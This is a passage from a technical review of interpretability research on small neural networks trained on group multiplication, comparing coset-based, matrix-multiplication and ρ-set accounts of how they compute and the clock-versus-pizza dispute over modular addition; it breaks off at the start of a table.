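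For simple neurons, describing the response as an "approximate coset" adds little to describing it as a sinusoid. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies their theorem, and the sinusoid also gives the strength of the response. Their definition sets no limit on the length of a run, so the whole group qualifies. Adding a maximum length would make the claim stronger and allow experiments to refute it.

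Cosets are more useful for describing neurons that aren't single sinusoids. About a quarter of the runs contained neurons that combine several sinusoids. In one network modulo 91, a cluster of four such neurons combined frequencies 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42. No single sinusoid describes these neurons well. But all six frequencies are multiples of 7, so the neurons' activations depend only on an input's remainder modulo 13, and the inputs that share a remainder form an exact coset.

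The idea extends to other groups. Stander and colleagues found coset circuits for permutations, and *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* reports both exact and approximate cosets in dihedral groups. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for all groups.

### Elementary p-groups: exact cosets at every frequency

Every finite commutative group has the same structure as a set of lists of numbers added coordinate by coordinate, where each coordinate has its own modulus. He and colleagues use this fact to generalise modular addition. In an elementary p-group, every coordinate has the same prime modulus p. For example, C₅ × C₅ consists of the 25 pairs (x,y), with both coordinates added modulo 5.

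A wave on this group has one frequency for each coordinate, as in cos(2π(f₁x + f₂y)/5). Its value depends only on f₁x + f₂y modulo 5, so every wave except the constant one sorts the 25 elements into five cosets of five. Exact cosets are therefore unavoidable, even though 5 is prime. If the neurons are simple and their phases are independent, the torus has 25 points, and 25 of the 625 input pairs map to each point.

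*Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of geometry in trained networks. The representations were tori in four dimensions that encoded cosets, and individual neurons activated only on coset structures. For p = 2, each circle would have only two positions, so a simple-neuron cluster would give four points in a plane instead of a torus.

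They also found that the neurons' activation strengths follow the Lee metric. The Lee distance between two lists is the number of steps between their entries in each coordinate, going the shorter way round, summed over all coordinates. The left side of the condition |m| + |m′| < n′/2 for a simple neuron is also a Lee distance, between the input pair and the neuron's preferred pair.

They describe the overall algorithm as a multidimensional Chinese Remainder Theorem. In C₅ × C₅, one wave can narrow the answer to a coset of five elements. A second wave, whose frequencies aren't a multiple of the first wave's modulo 5, narrows it to a single element.

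### Point clusters that are not cosets

Multiplication modulo a composite number is not a group operation on the full set of numbers. Modulo 15, for example, 4·3 and 14·3 both equal 12, so multiplication by 3 can't be undone. The number 3 is a zero divisor, meaning that its product with some nonzero number, here 5, is zero.

In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the multiplication table modulo 165 (3·5·11). They sorted the elements into classes by their greatest common divisor with 165 and found that the embeddings followed these classes. The table gives the main frequencies in each class and their share of the embedding's variance. The last column shows how well waves at these frequencies fit the logits.

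| Greatest common divisor with 165 | Elements | Main frequencies | Share of variance | Fit to the logits (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 86.9% |
| 11 | 8 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| 15 | 10 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| 33 | 4 | – | – | 80.2% |
| 55 | 2 | – | – | 99.4% |
| 165 | 1 | – | – | – |

The classes have different sizes, so they can't be the cosets of one subgroup. But each class is a group under multiplication modulo 165, with its own identity element. In the class of 3, the identity is 111; for example, 111·3 = 333 ≡ 3 (mod 165).

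As with the discrete logarithm, the Fourier structure appears only when the elements are in the right order. When Chen and colleagues separated the embedding matrix by class and ordered each class according to its own multiplication, a few frequencies dominated in the larger classes. Describing the classes also took fewer principal components than describing random sets of the same size. In a plot of the first three components, related classes occupied structured regions with repeated curves. The members of an exact coset would instead coincide at the relevant frequency, forming a point cluster with no curve inside it.

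Chen and colleagues propose that the network first identifies the class of the product and then uses that class's waves to choose among its members. One attention head showed blocks that matched the classes, which is consistent with the first step. The fit to the logits compares only answers within the correct class, so it tests only the second step. This fit is weakest for the largest class.

A possible simpler explanation is that the network processes a number modulo 165 as three separate remainders, modulo 3, 5 and 11. Multiplication acts on each remainder separately, and an element's class depends only on which of its remainders are zero, so such a network would show the classes without a separate step to identify them. It would also use the same frequencies in different classes. Chen and colleagues observed this in one neuron, where the classes of 3 and 5 shared the frequencies for the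 modulo-11 part. They describe their evidence as correlational and leave experiments that alter the network to future work.

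## Non-commutative groups: coset clusters and the representations behind them

In a cyclic group, which elements share a position depends only on the frequency. In a non-commutative group, it also depends on which vector the neurons use, so the same irrep can give either a few tight clusters or a separate point for every element. A short rule connects these clusters to cosets and settles part of a dispute about what the networks compute.

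### Why cosets appear as points

Take an irrep ρ and a vector w in the space where its matrices act. Suppose a subgroup H fixes w, meaning that ρ(h)w = w for every h in H. Then for any element g,

ρ(gh)w = ρ(g)ρ(h)w = ρ(g)w.

All members of the left coset gH therefore send w to the same point. If H is the stabiliser of w, the subgroup of all elements that fix w, then different cosets send w to different points. The set of these points is the orbit of w. It has exactly one point for each left coset of H, so its size is the order of the group divided by the order of H.

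This agrees with the earlier result for cyclic groups. The only rotation of the plane that fixes a nonzero vector is the rotation by zero, so every nonzero vector has the same stabiliser and the choice of w makes no difference. A reflection, however, fixes only the vectors on its mirror line.

The smallest example is S₃, the permutations of three objects. Its two-dimensional irrep permutes the corners of an equilateral triangle. If w points to a corner, the reflection through that corner fixes it, so the six permutations send w to three points, with two permutations at each. If w lies off every mirror line, only the identity fixes it and there are six points. With w at 30 degrees from a mirror line, the points form a regular hexagon. At 5 degrees, they form three pairs, with the points in each pair 10 degrees apart. A plot of these pairs would look like three slightly noisy cosets, although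 all six points are distinct.

The colouring has to match the side on which the subgroup acts. In the notation used earlier for D₃, which is the same group as S₃, let H = {e, s}. The triangle's corners then hold the left cosets {e, s}, {r, rs} and {r², r²s}. The right cosets are {e, s}, {r, r²s} and {r², rs}. Colouring the points by right coset gives one corner a single colour and each of the other two a mixture of two colours. An analyst who tried only right cosets could conclude that the triangle is unrelated to H.

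### Six points in five dimensions

A larger example comes from S₅, acting on five objects labeled 0 to 4. The 4·5 = 20 permutations x → ux + t modulo 5, with u nonzero, form a subgroup called the Frobenius group F₂₀, which has 120/20 = 6 cosets in S₅. One of the two five-dimensional irreps of S₅ contains a nonzero vector that F₂₀ fixes, so this vector has six images, each produced by the 20 permutations in one coset.

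The six points are all the same distance apart, because S₅ can carry any pair of them to any other pair and the matrices of the irrep preserve distances. If the vectors have length 1, all 15 distances are 1.55. Six equidistant points need five dimensions, just as the four corners of a regular tetrahedron need three.

PCA of these points gives five equal eigenvalues, so the choice of axes is again arbitrary, and a plot of the first two components shows only 40% of the variance. One choice of axes shows a regular hexagon, which could suggest a cyclic order that the points don't have, since another choice gives a hexagon with the points in a different order. A third choice puts four cosets at the corners of a square and the other two on top of each other in the centre. The safe check is to compute the distances between the points in all five components.

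Colouring by cosets from the wrong side is misleading here too. If the points stand for left cosets but are coloured by right cosets, only the point for F₂₀ itself has a single colour. Each of the other five points holds 20 permutations, four from each of the five right cosets other than F₂₀.

The other five-dimensional irrep has the same matrices, but with the sign flipped for odd permutations. The ten odd members of F₂₀ therefore send w to −w instead of fixing it. The stabiliser shrinks to the ten even members, and the orbit grows to 12 points, the original six and their opposites. Two irreps of the same dimension can therefore produce different numbers of point clusters.

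### The claim that networks multiply matrices

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks use irreps directly, in three steps:

1. The embeddings turn the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The ReLU neurons multiply these matrices to get ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. The outgoing weights give each answer c the score tr ρ(abc⁻¹), where tr is the trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal.

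The trace of ρ(g), as a function of g, is the character of ρ. It is largest when ρ(g) is the identity matrix, which always happens for c = ab. In the standard irrep of S₅, the character of a permutation is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus 1. It is 4 for the identity and at most 2 for any other permutation, so the trace for the correct answer exceeds every other by at least 2. For addition modulo n, the trace is 2cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), so the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described for modular addition is a special case.

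Much of the evidence concerned the logits. In the main S₅ network, they had a correlation of 0.767 with the character of the standard irrep, 0.509 with that of the sign irrep and zero with those of the other irreps. The two characters are uncorrelated, and together they explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the logits with this two-character approximation, the test loss fell by 70%.

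This is strong evidence about the form of the output but weak evidence about how the network produces it. The proposal doesn't specify how a sum of ReLUs multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices, which is the step that would distinguish the algorithm from its rivals. Wu and colleagues later raised this objection.

### The claim that neurons detect cosets

Stander and colleagues also began by observing that each neuron concentrates on one irrep. They changed their interpretation after plotting a histogram of one neuron's preactivations from the left input in an S₅ network. This is the neuron whose concentration score fell sharply between 100,000 and 130,000 training steps. The 120 values formed a few narrow spikes, each containing complete cosets of F₂₀. The orbit explains such a histogram because the neuron projects the six equidistant points onto a single direction.

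Stander and colleagues then searched through all subgroups and found the same pattern in almost every neuron. Apart from A₅, which the sign neurons use, these subgroups aren't normal. They found that the networks work around this by pairing each subgroup H with one of its conjugates, which are the subgroups of the form gHg⁻¹. In S₅, for example, the subgroup of permutations that fix object 1 is conjugate to the subgroup of those that fix object 5.

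Such a neuron needs only simple information about each factor. Let ab mean "apply b, then a", and suppose that the neuron's job is to test whether ab sends object j to place i. Object j first goes to place b(j). From there, a sends it to place i exactly when b(j) = a⁻¹(i). The neuron therefore assigns a different number v(k) to each place k, for example 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and computes

ReLU[ v(a⁻¹(i)) − v(b(j)) ].

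The left term is constant on right cosets of the subgroup that fixes i, and the right term is constant on left cosets of the subgroup that fixes j. The two terms cancel exactly when ab sends j to i.

The two terms have 25 possible combinations. Their difference is zero in five, positive in ten and negative in ten. If the neuron is active, ab does not send j to i. If it is inactive, the chance that ab does so is only one in three, because the ReLU also sets the ten negative differences to zero. Stander and colleagues therefore argue that the network needs more neurons with other values, such as one with the signs reversed, to provide the information each neuron misses.

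The outgoing weights lower the score of every answer that an active neuron rules out. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of object and place, and only the correct permutation is consistent with all of them. In this account the network finds the answer by intersecting cosets, without ever multiplying matrices.

### How much the evidence separates the two claims

Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign irrep, where the "matrices" are just +1 and −1. They also showed that the correlation with characters is not evidence for the matrix account over the coset account. For the standard irrep, counting shared cosets ranks the answers in the same order as taking the trace. Two permutations lie in the same left coset of the subgroup that fixes j when they send j to the same place. The number of objects that ab and c send to the same place is the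 number that c⁻¹ab fixes, which is 1 plus the standard character of c⁻¹ab.

Some of their evidence against the matrix account is less decisive. Outgoing weights had an average correlation of 0.814 among neurons that test for the same coset, and −0.002 among neurons whose subgroups were merely conjugate. They took this as a sign that the network organises its output by coset and not by irrep, but neurons within one irrep can show the same pattern. If 25 neurons in the standard irrep each test one object and one place, each neuron's weights have a correlation of −1/4 with those of eight others and 1/16 with those of the remaining 16. The average is −0.04, close to the measured −0.002.

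The neurons for D₁₀, the subgroup of order 10 formed by the even members of F₂₀, lay in one of the two five-dimensional irreps in some runs and in the other irrep in other runs. Stander and colleagues also argue that these circuits behave identically, so labelling them by irrep creates a difference where none exists. The orbits contradict this if each circuit lies in a single irrep. In one of these irreps, F₂₀ fixes every vector that D₁₀ fixes, so a neuron can take only six values. In the other, the orbit has 12 points, so a neuron can take 12 values. The search may have reported D₁₀ for both because a function that is constant on the cosets of F₂₀ is also constant on those of D₁₀.

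The function that is 1 on a subgroup and 0 elsewhere usually contains several irreps, yet each trained neuron used only one. Stander and colleagues reported that the neurons' values on the different cosets made all other irreps cancel, but they couldn't explain why. The single-irrep theorem of He and colleagues gives a reason under idealised training conditions.

### ρ-sets: where the two accounts meet

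Wu and colleagues looked for structure that both groups of researchers had missed. They wrote each neuron's left, right and output functions in terms of the irrep's matrices and fitted the coefficients. Since the coefficient matrices have rank one, two vectors describe each function. They then clustered these vectors with k-means. The vectors fell into a few tight clusters, and the irrep permuted the cluster centres. Wu and colleagues call a set of vectors that the irrep permutes in this way a ρ-set.

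In the standard irrep of S₅, the smallest ρ-set is the set of five evenly spaced vectors, and in the irrep of F₂₀ it is the six equidistant points. Some smaller irreps can be drawn without losing any dimensions. Networks trained on S₄ gave the four corners of a tetrahedron, and those trained on A₅ gave the 12 corners of an icosahedron. Each point in these pictures is a vector that neurons use, not an input or input pair as in the PCA plots of earlier sections.

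Write q₁, q₂, … for the vectors in a ρ-set. A complete circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair (qᵢ, qⱼ), and all these neurons share one more vector, p. Up to scale, their functions are

l(a) = qᵢ · ρ(a)p,  r(b) = −p · ρ(b)qⱼ,  u(c) = −qᵢ · ρ(c)qⱼ.

The standard irrep shows most clearly how this relates to the coset circuit. Let v(k) = p · q_k, the position of q_k, one point of the ρ-set, along the direction p. Since ρ permutes the five vectors, l(a) becomes v(a⁻¹(i)) and r(b) becomes −v(b(j)). The neuron's activation then equals the formula above for a neuron that tests whether ab sends j to i.

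The whole circuit can also be checked by hand. Apart from a constant that is the same for every answer, its score for c is

−Σⱼ ReLU[ v(a⁻¹(c(j))) − v(b(j)) ].

If c = ab, every difference in the sum is zero. For any other answer, some differences are nonzero, provided that v has five different values. The five differences always add up to zero, because a⁻¹c and b each run through every place once, so at least one difference is positive, which lowers that answer's score. So 25 neurons are enough for the correct answer to always score highest. The reversed neurons that Stander and colleagues thought necessary aren't needed, because whenever the ReLU sets a negative difference to zero, another neuron in the same sum has a positive one.

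The ρ-set formulas specify the value a neuron gives to each coset, its outgoing weights and how it fits with other neurons, none of which follows from the neuron being constant on cosets. They also describe the computation that the matrix account leaves unexplained. The neurons compute differences between positions along p and never form the product ρ(a)ρ(b).

Wu and colleagues prove that a single function on the group is a projection of such an orbit exactly when it fits both earlier descriptions, meaning that it lies in one irrep and is constant on the cosets of a nontrivial subgroup. Neither condition implies the other. The standard character lies in one irrep, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it isn't constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup. The indicator function of the 12 permutations in S₅ that map {1,2,3} and {4,5} to themselves is constant on cosets but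 has components in three irreps, including the trivial one.

### What a ρ-set circuit predicts for logits and plots

The score of a ρ-set circuit depends on a, b and c only through the element a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity when c is correct. Because of this property, which Wu and colleagues call bi-equivariance, the circuit separates right from wrong answers by the same margin for every input pair. But the score isn't generally a character, even for S₃. The table compares the circuit's score for v = (1, 0, −1) with the character of the two-dimensional irrep.

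| a⁻¹cb⁻¹ | Circuit score | Character |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (correct answer) | 0 | 2 |
| Swap of 1 and 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Swap of 2 and 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Swap of 1 and 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Either rotation of all three | −2 | −1 |

The three swaps have the same character, so a network that computed characters would give them the same score. Here, one swap gets a lower score because it moves objects further along p. With many vectors p spread over all directions, these differences would average out and the score would equal the character.

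This lets us check whether the main network of Chughtai and colleagues used a single p. For S₅, the five-vector circuit with a single p can have a correlation of at most 0.76 with the standard character, but the part of their network's logits outside the sign character had a correlation of at least 0.89. A single p would also give the standard part of each embedding lookup table rank 4, but they reported rank 16. Their network therefore probably used several vectors p, unlike the simplest circuit of Wu and colleagues, although its neurons could still use the same five points.

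The shared vector also affects what PCA shows. If the lookup table for b has all 25 neurons of a standard circuit as columns, then each row, apart from signs and repeated columns, contains v(b(1)), …, v(b(5)), which is a rearrangement of the same five numbers. The 120 permutations therefore give 120 different points, although every neuron is constant on cosets. For S₃, the points form the hexagon again. If the table includes only neurons with the same qⱼ, the columns are all proportional, and the points collapse onto five spots on a line. Five equidistant spots in four dimensions appear only if neurons share qⱼ but use different vectors p.

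If the PCA of an irrep's whole neuron cluster shows no point clusters, that is therefore not evidence against coset neurons. Testing for them requires looking at individual neurons or extracting the vectors q from the weights as Wu and colleagues did.

Their account also has limits, since 45 of their 100 S₅ networks departed from it in at least one of two ways. In some networks, p varied between neurons of the same irrep, though the different vectors still lay in a plane. These networks had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a worse solution. Other networks lacked some of the pairs (qᵢ, qⱼ). Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum, much as a modular-addition network approximates an integral over phases.

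### Dihedral and alternating groups: clusters as graphs

Later work has moved from single neurons to the structure of whole neuron clusters. McCracken, Wei and colleagues, in *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, found in 2025 that preactivations in dihedral networks concentrate on exact and approximate cosets. The larger study *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes each neuron cluster as a Cayley graph. It describes an algorithm with three levels, shared by transformers and networks without attention:

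- Each neuron is active on a coset or an approximate coset.
- Each neuron cluster solves a smaller problem by finding which class of elements the answer belongs to.
- The logits combine these partial answers linearly.

The number of clusters grows only logarithmically, as it does for modular addition. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* also makes the stronger claim that it characterises every cluster networks can learn on this task.

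The geometry of the irreps makes it plausible that exact and approximate cosets occur together. In a two-dimensional irrep of D₅₉, the reflection in a mirror line fixes any vector w on that line, so the group's 118 elements send w to 59 evenly spaced points on a circle, two elements to each point. The two elements at each point form an exact coset of a subgroup of order 2. The elements at a run of neighbouring points form an approximate coset, as in addition modulo 59. If w lies off the mirror lines, its images form two interleaved sets of 59 points, one from rotations and one from reflections.

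For alternating groups, which consist of the even permutations, Cayley graphs are not general enough. The clusters are Schreier coset graphs, according to the abstract of a July 2026 workshop talk listed on Sihui Wei's page at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. *Schreier-Coset Graph Rewiring* (2026), a paper on a different kind of network, defines the vertices of such a graph as the left cosets gH of a subgroup H, with an edge joining gH to sgH for each chosen generator s. *Schreier-Coset Graph Propagation* (2025) describes the same graph as a Cayley graph with the members of each coset merged into one vertex.

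In an orbit, the edges for s join each point to its image under ρ(s). In the icosahedron that Wu and colleagues found for A₅, each vertex has a stabiliser of order 5, so the 60 elements give 12 vertices. If ρ(s) is a fifth of a turn about the line through two opposite vertices, it fixes those two and moves the other ten around two pentagons. The edges for s therefore form two five-sided cycles and two loops.

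If H is normal, its cosets form a group, and the Schreier coset graph is a Cayley graph of that group. Every subgroup of a cyclic group is normal, which is why studies of modular addition needed only Cayley graphs. Alternating groups on five or more objects have no normal subgroups except the trivial one and the whole group, so the cosets of their other subgroups don't form a group. Dihedral groups also have non-normal subgroups, such as the one generated by a reflection. But in the D₅₉ example, the coset graph for a one-step rotation is a ring of 59 points, which is also a Cayley graph of C₅₉.

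The name "Schreier coset graph" isn't very informative, because it applies whenever a group permutes a set of points and can move any point to any other. The points then correspond to the cosets of a subgroup, and the group's generators define the graph's edges. Any complete ρ-set qualifies, though the name does rule out a cluster whose points the group doesn't permute. The informative findings are which subgroups appear, how the points are arranged in space, and how the network uses them.

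The results for dihedral and alternating groups fit McCracken and colleagues' conjecture about all groups, but each new family of groups has so far needed a somewhat broader definition of the structure.

### A dihedral and a dicyclic group with the same characters

If characters can't distinguish the matrix account from the coset account, one option is to test whether networks treat two groups with identical characters differently. A researcher with a background in pure mathematics did this with the dihedral group D₅₂ and a dicyclic group, both of order 104, in an experiment posted to an online forum in June 2026.

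Like the dihedral group, the dicyclic group consists of 52 rotation-like elements and 52 others that reverse the order of the rotations. Each of these others squares to the identity in the dihedral group and to the half-turn in the dicyclic group. The two groups nevertheless have the same character table, which lists the trace of every irrep on every conjugacy class.

| | Dihedral | Dicyclic |
|---|---|---|
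| Complex irreps of dimension 1 and 2 | 4 and 25 | 4 and 25 |
| Subgroups of order 2 | 53 | 1 |
| Two-dimensional irreps of real type | 25 | 12 |
| Two-dimensional irreps of quaternionic type | 0 | 13 |

A two-dimensional irrep of real type can be written with real 2 × 2 matrices, but one of quaternionic type needs either complex 2 × 2 matrices or real 4 × 4 matrices.

The experimenter trained a one-layer transformer with 64-dimensional embeddings on 40% of each multiplication table, using 138 random seeds per group. The dihedral networks generalised in 129 runs, after about 22,000 epochs on average, and the dicyclic networks in 112, after about 40,000. The experimenter compared the trained weights for the 105 seeds for which both networks had generalised.

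To test the coset account, the experimenter trained linear classifiers to predict the product's coset from the transformer's internal activations, and they often reached 100% accuracy. As a control, the experimenter predicted the same cosets using only the irreps that held most of the embedding's energy, usually four or five of the 29. The control did equally well or better. In an earlier round with 27 pairs of networks, the classifiers' accuracy averaged 0.055 below the control's for the dihedral group and 0.044 below it for the dicyclic group. The classifiers therefore decoded no coset information beyond what the irreps already in use provide.

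This null result is weaker evidence against the coset account than it seems. A coset neuron that lies in a single irrep is a combination of that irrep's matrix entries, so a network made entirely of such neurons would also have no coset information beyond its irreps. The classifiers also covered only the seven proper, nontrivial normal subgroups of each group. The circuits that Stander and colleagues described for permutations rely mostly on subgroups that aren't normal. The counterparts of those subgroups in the dihedral group are the ones generated by a single reflection, which the experiment left out.

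The irreps themselves provide a better argument against exact cosets. In 12 of the 13 quaternionic irreps, no element except the identity fixes any nonzero vector. Every nonzero vector therefore has an orbit of 104 distinct points, so a neuron confined to such an irrep can't be constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup. The dicyclic networks developed quaternionic structure. In 94 of the 105 pairs, it became concentrated no earlier than the real structure did, typically about 10,500 epochs later and shortly before the network generalised. If the networks need these irreps, exact cosets can't be the whole explanation, although approximate cosets still could be. The study didn't test whether the networks needed the quaternionic irreps by removing them after training.

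The experimenter fitted the logits once with the full matrices of the irreps and once with only their traces, and recorded how much more variance the full matrices explained. This gap averaged 0.063 for the dihedral networks and 0.038 for the dicyclic ones, and the dihedral gap was larger in 70 of the 105 pairs (p = 0.0019). The experimenter had expected the opposite, because a real irrep has fewer independent numbers to represent. A ρ-set circuit with a single vector p would produce a positive gap, as the S₃ table illustrates, but the larger gap in the dihedral networks remains unexplained.

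The effect also depends on a minority of runs. It remained significant after removing the five dihedral networks with the largest gaps, but not after removing the top ten. In the earlier round of 27 pairs, the averages were 0.074 and 0.055, which did not differ significantly (p = 0.25). The experimenter had concluded that there was no effect, rather than too little data to detect one, but the larger sample overturned that conclusion.

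Networks without attention gave broadly the same results over 31 seeds. They took about 5,700 epochs on the dihedral group and 15,800 on the dicyclic group. The gap between matrices and traces was again larger for the dihedral group, at 0.021 compared with 0.012. The dihedral group's coset excess over the control was slightly positive, at 0.019, but not distinguishable from zero.

Even the difference in training speed may depend on network size. In a preliminary test with embeddings four times as wide and four seeds per group, the dicyclic networks generalised about as fast as the dihedral ones. All the results also come from one pair of groups, so they can't separate the effect of quaternionic irreps from other differences between the groups.

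## Inferring the algorithm from the shape: the clock and pizza dispute

The most direct argument from a shape to an algorithm concerns modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that small transformers learn two different algorithms for this task. In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues replied that both are the same algorithm, because the neurons form the same shape in both cases. The two teams studied some of the same trained networks, so they disagree mainly about what a shape can establish about an algorithm.

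### Adding angles or averaging points

Nanda and colleagues described the first algorithm in 2023. The network places a and b on a circle at the angles θa and θb and adds the angles, much as a clock's hour hand moves from 10 to 1 in three hours. Adding angles means multiplying coordinates:

cos(θa + θb) = cosθa·cosθb − sinθa·sinθb
sin(θa + θb) = sinθa·cosθb + cosθa·sinθb

The algorithm that Zhong and colleagues called the clock computes a point on a circle that depends only on a + b. The logit for answer c is cos(θa + θb − θc), so the correct answer gets the same score for every input pair.

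The pizza, their second algorithm, averages the two points. This gives the disc described earlier, with all pairs of equal sum on one line through the centre. The network has to find the line closest to the average, which amounts to choosing a pair of opposite slices. This takes only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. For example, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, so it doubles an angle without any multiplication of inputs. The logit is

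|cos((θa − θb)/2)| · cos(θa + θb − θc),

which is the annulus formula from the section on cyclic groups.

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that add a and b modulo 59, Model A with uniform attention and Model B with learnable attention. When they reduced the embeddings to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in Model A's logits, and the clock formula explained 75%. With its first circle alone, Model A answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b. Model B's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. With three circles, Model B reached 100% accuracy and Model A reached 91.4%.

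In the uniform-attention transformer of Yip and colleagues, by contrast, the clock formula fitted the complete logits better. The difference probably arises because reducing the embeddings to one circle removes a weak second wave that helps on inputs where the pizza algorithm fails. Zhong and colleagues had found such waves as extra circles in the embeddings and called them accompanying pizzas. The pizza formula can therefore fit a uniform-attention network better when its embeddings are reduced to one circle, even if the clock formula better fits its complete logits.

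### Two measures to separate them

Zhong and colleagues defined two measures for classifying networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the logit for output c with respect to the embeddings of inputs a and b, averaged over many triples (a,b,c). It is 1 if the two gradients always point the same way.

Distance irrelevance uses only the logits of correct answers. For each difference d, one takes the standard deviation of these logits over the pairs with a − b = d. The measure is

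q = (average of these standard deviations over all d) / (standard deviation over all pairs).

A value near 0 means that the difference between the inputs almost determines the correct logit, as the pizza formula predicts.

| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact pizza | 1 | 0 |
| Model A, uniform attention | 0.994 | 0.17 |
| Model B, learnable attention | 0.334 | 0.85 |
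| Exact clock | 0 | undefined |

An exact pizza's logits depend only on the sum of the two embeddings, so its gradients with respect to them are identical and their cosine similarity is 1. For an exact clock, the cosine similarity is cos(θa − θb), which averages to zero. The exact clock's correct logits are all equal, so its distance irrelevance is zero divided by zero. For a nearly exact clock, the distance irrelevance depends on the remaining noise.

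Model B therefore differs noticeably from an exact clock. If the logits vary by a similar amount at every distance, distance explains a fraction 1 − q² of their variance, which is 97% for Model A and still 28% for Model B.

To study the change from one algorithm to the other, Zhong and colleagues trained networks with mixtures of uniform attention (an attention rate of 0) and ordinary learnable attention (a rate of 1). As the rate rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at higher rates. But learnable attention didn't guarantee a clock. After several tries at width 1,024, they found a network with an attention rate of 1 that was a pizza by their criteria, with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. Another network with the same attention rate showed a pizza-like pattern early in training and lost it later.

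### A disc in the clock model

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found preactivation discs in two attention networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as a clock and the other as a pizza.

The clock and the pizza both need just two components, so the share of variance in the first two doesn't distinguish them by itself. If attention had already added the angles, the 3,481 input pairs would lie on 59 points of a circle, with 59 pairs at each point. Instead, the activations fill the interior of the disc and are concentrated where a = b, which is evidence that attention had not added the angles.

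Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues add that the clock can't occur under the conditions of their disc-or-torus theorem. By itself, this is weak evidence against the clock, because the theorem assumes simple neurons, which by definition contain no wave in a + b. The argument depends on measurements showing that simple neurons fit the first layer well.

Whether a disc in the preactivations counts against the clock algorithm depends on where the clock is supposed to multiply its inputs. Zhong and colleagues attribute the multiplication to attention, and a disc contradicts that version. Yip and colleagues attribute it to the hidden layer, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) attributes it to attention and the hidden layer together. A disc is compatible with the last two versions, because preactivations are the values before the hidden layer's ReLU is applied.

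### Comparing phases across hundreds of networks

Two models are a small sample, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also compared the four designs statistically. They define the phase alignment distribution of a design as follows:

1. Train a network from a random start.
2. Pick one of its neurons at random.
3. Record the input pair (a,b) that activates this neuron most strongly.

A simple neuron peaks where both its cosines peak, so the recorded pair (a, b) has a = b when the neuron's two phases are equal. Pairs concentrated on the diagonal a = b indicate discs, and pairs spread over the whole grid indicate tori. Distance from the diagonal can be read as a phase difference only after remapping the inputs.

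The paper also uses the centre of mass of a neuron's activity in place of its peak. The formula in its appendix weights each pair by the absolute value of the preactivation. For a simple neuron, this value is as large at the opposite point of the torus as at the peak, so the weights nearly cancel, which makes the peak the safer choice.

The paper's main text gives 703 networks across all four designs, but its appendix twice gives 703 of each design, for a total of 2,812. The appendix is probably right, since 703 isn't divisible by four.

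To compare two distributions, the researchers used the maximum mean discrepancy. This method scores the similarity of two points from 1, when they coincide, down to 0, when they are far apart. The discrepancy is the square root of

(average similarity within the first sample) + (average within the second) − 2 · (average between the samples).

It is 0 for identical distributions and can't exceed √2, or about 1.41.

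The paper gives two sets of values comparing uniform with learnable attention. A figure caption gives 0.0237 for peaks and 0.0181 for centres of mass, but an appendix table gives 0.0338 and 0.0210. The table below uses the appendix values because the appendix explains how the researchers drew the samples and covers every pair of designs. The second column compares only the peaks' distances from the diagonal.

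| Designs compared | Peak positions | Distance from diagonal | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform and learnable attention | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Adding and uniform attention | 0.097 | 0.303 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Adding and learnable attention | 0.124 | 0.389 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Learnable attention and concatenating | 0.172 | 0.570 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
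| Uniform attention and concatenating | 0.199 | 0.632 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Adding and concatenating | 0.289 | 0.951 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

The two attention designs are the most similar pair in every column. This is good evidence that learnable attention rarely gives first-layer neurons a very different arrangement of phases.

The discrepancy measures how easily two distributions can be told apart, not how large the difference between them is. In the adding networks every neuron peaks exactly on the diagonal, so even a slight spread in another design stands out. When centres of mass are used, the distances from the diagonal in uniform-attention networks are closer to those in concatenating networks (a discrepancy of 0.702) than to those in adding networks (0.773). One heading in the paper calls the adding and attention designs nearly the same, but the appendix concludes that the attention networks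 are "far from vector addition".

The comparison also groups networks by attention design. Zhong and colleagues had already found a pizza in a network with full attention, so the two designs could overlap somewhat even if there are two algorithms. A sharper test would compare networks classed as clocks by Zhong and colleagues' measures with networks classed as pizzas.

### Counting holes layer by layer

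For deeper networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed Betti numbers, which count a shape's connected pieces, loops and enclosed cavities, in that order. A disc has (1,0,0), a circle (1,1,0) and a torus (1,2,1). The researchers trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers, using 100 random seeds for each model, and estimated each neuron cluster's Betti numbers from its 3,481 points. Their chart shows the share of each result but doesn't give percentages.

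| Design | First hidden layer | Later hidden layers | Logits |
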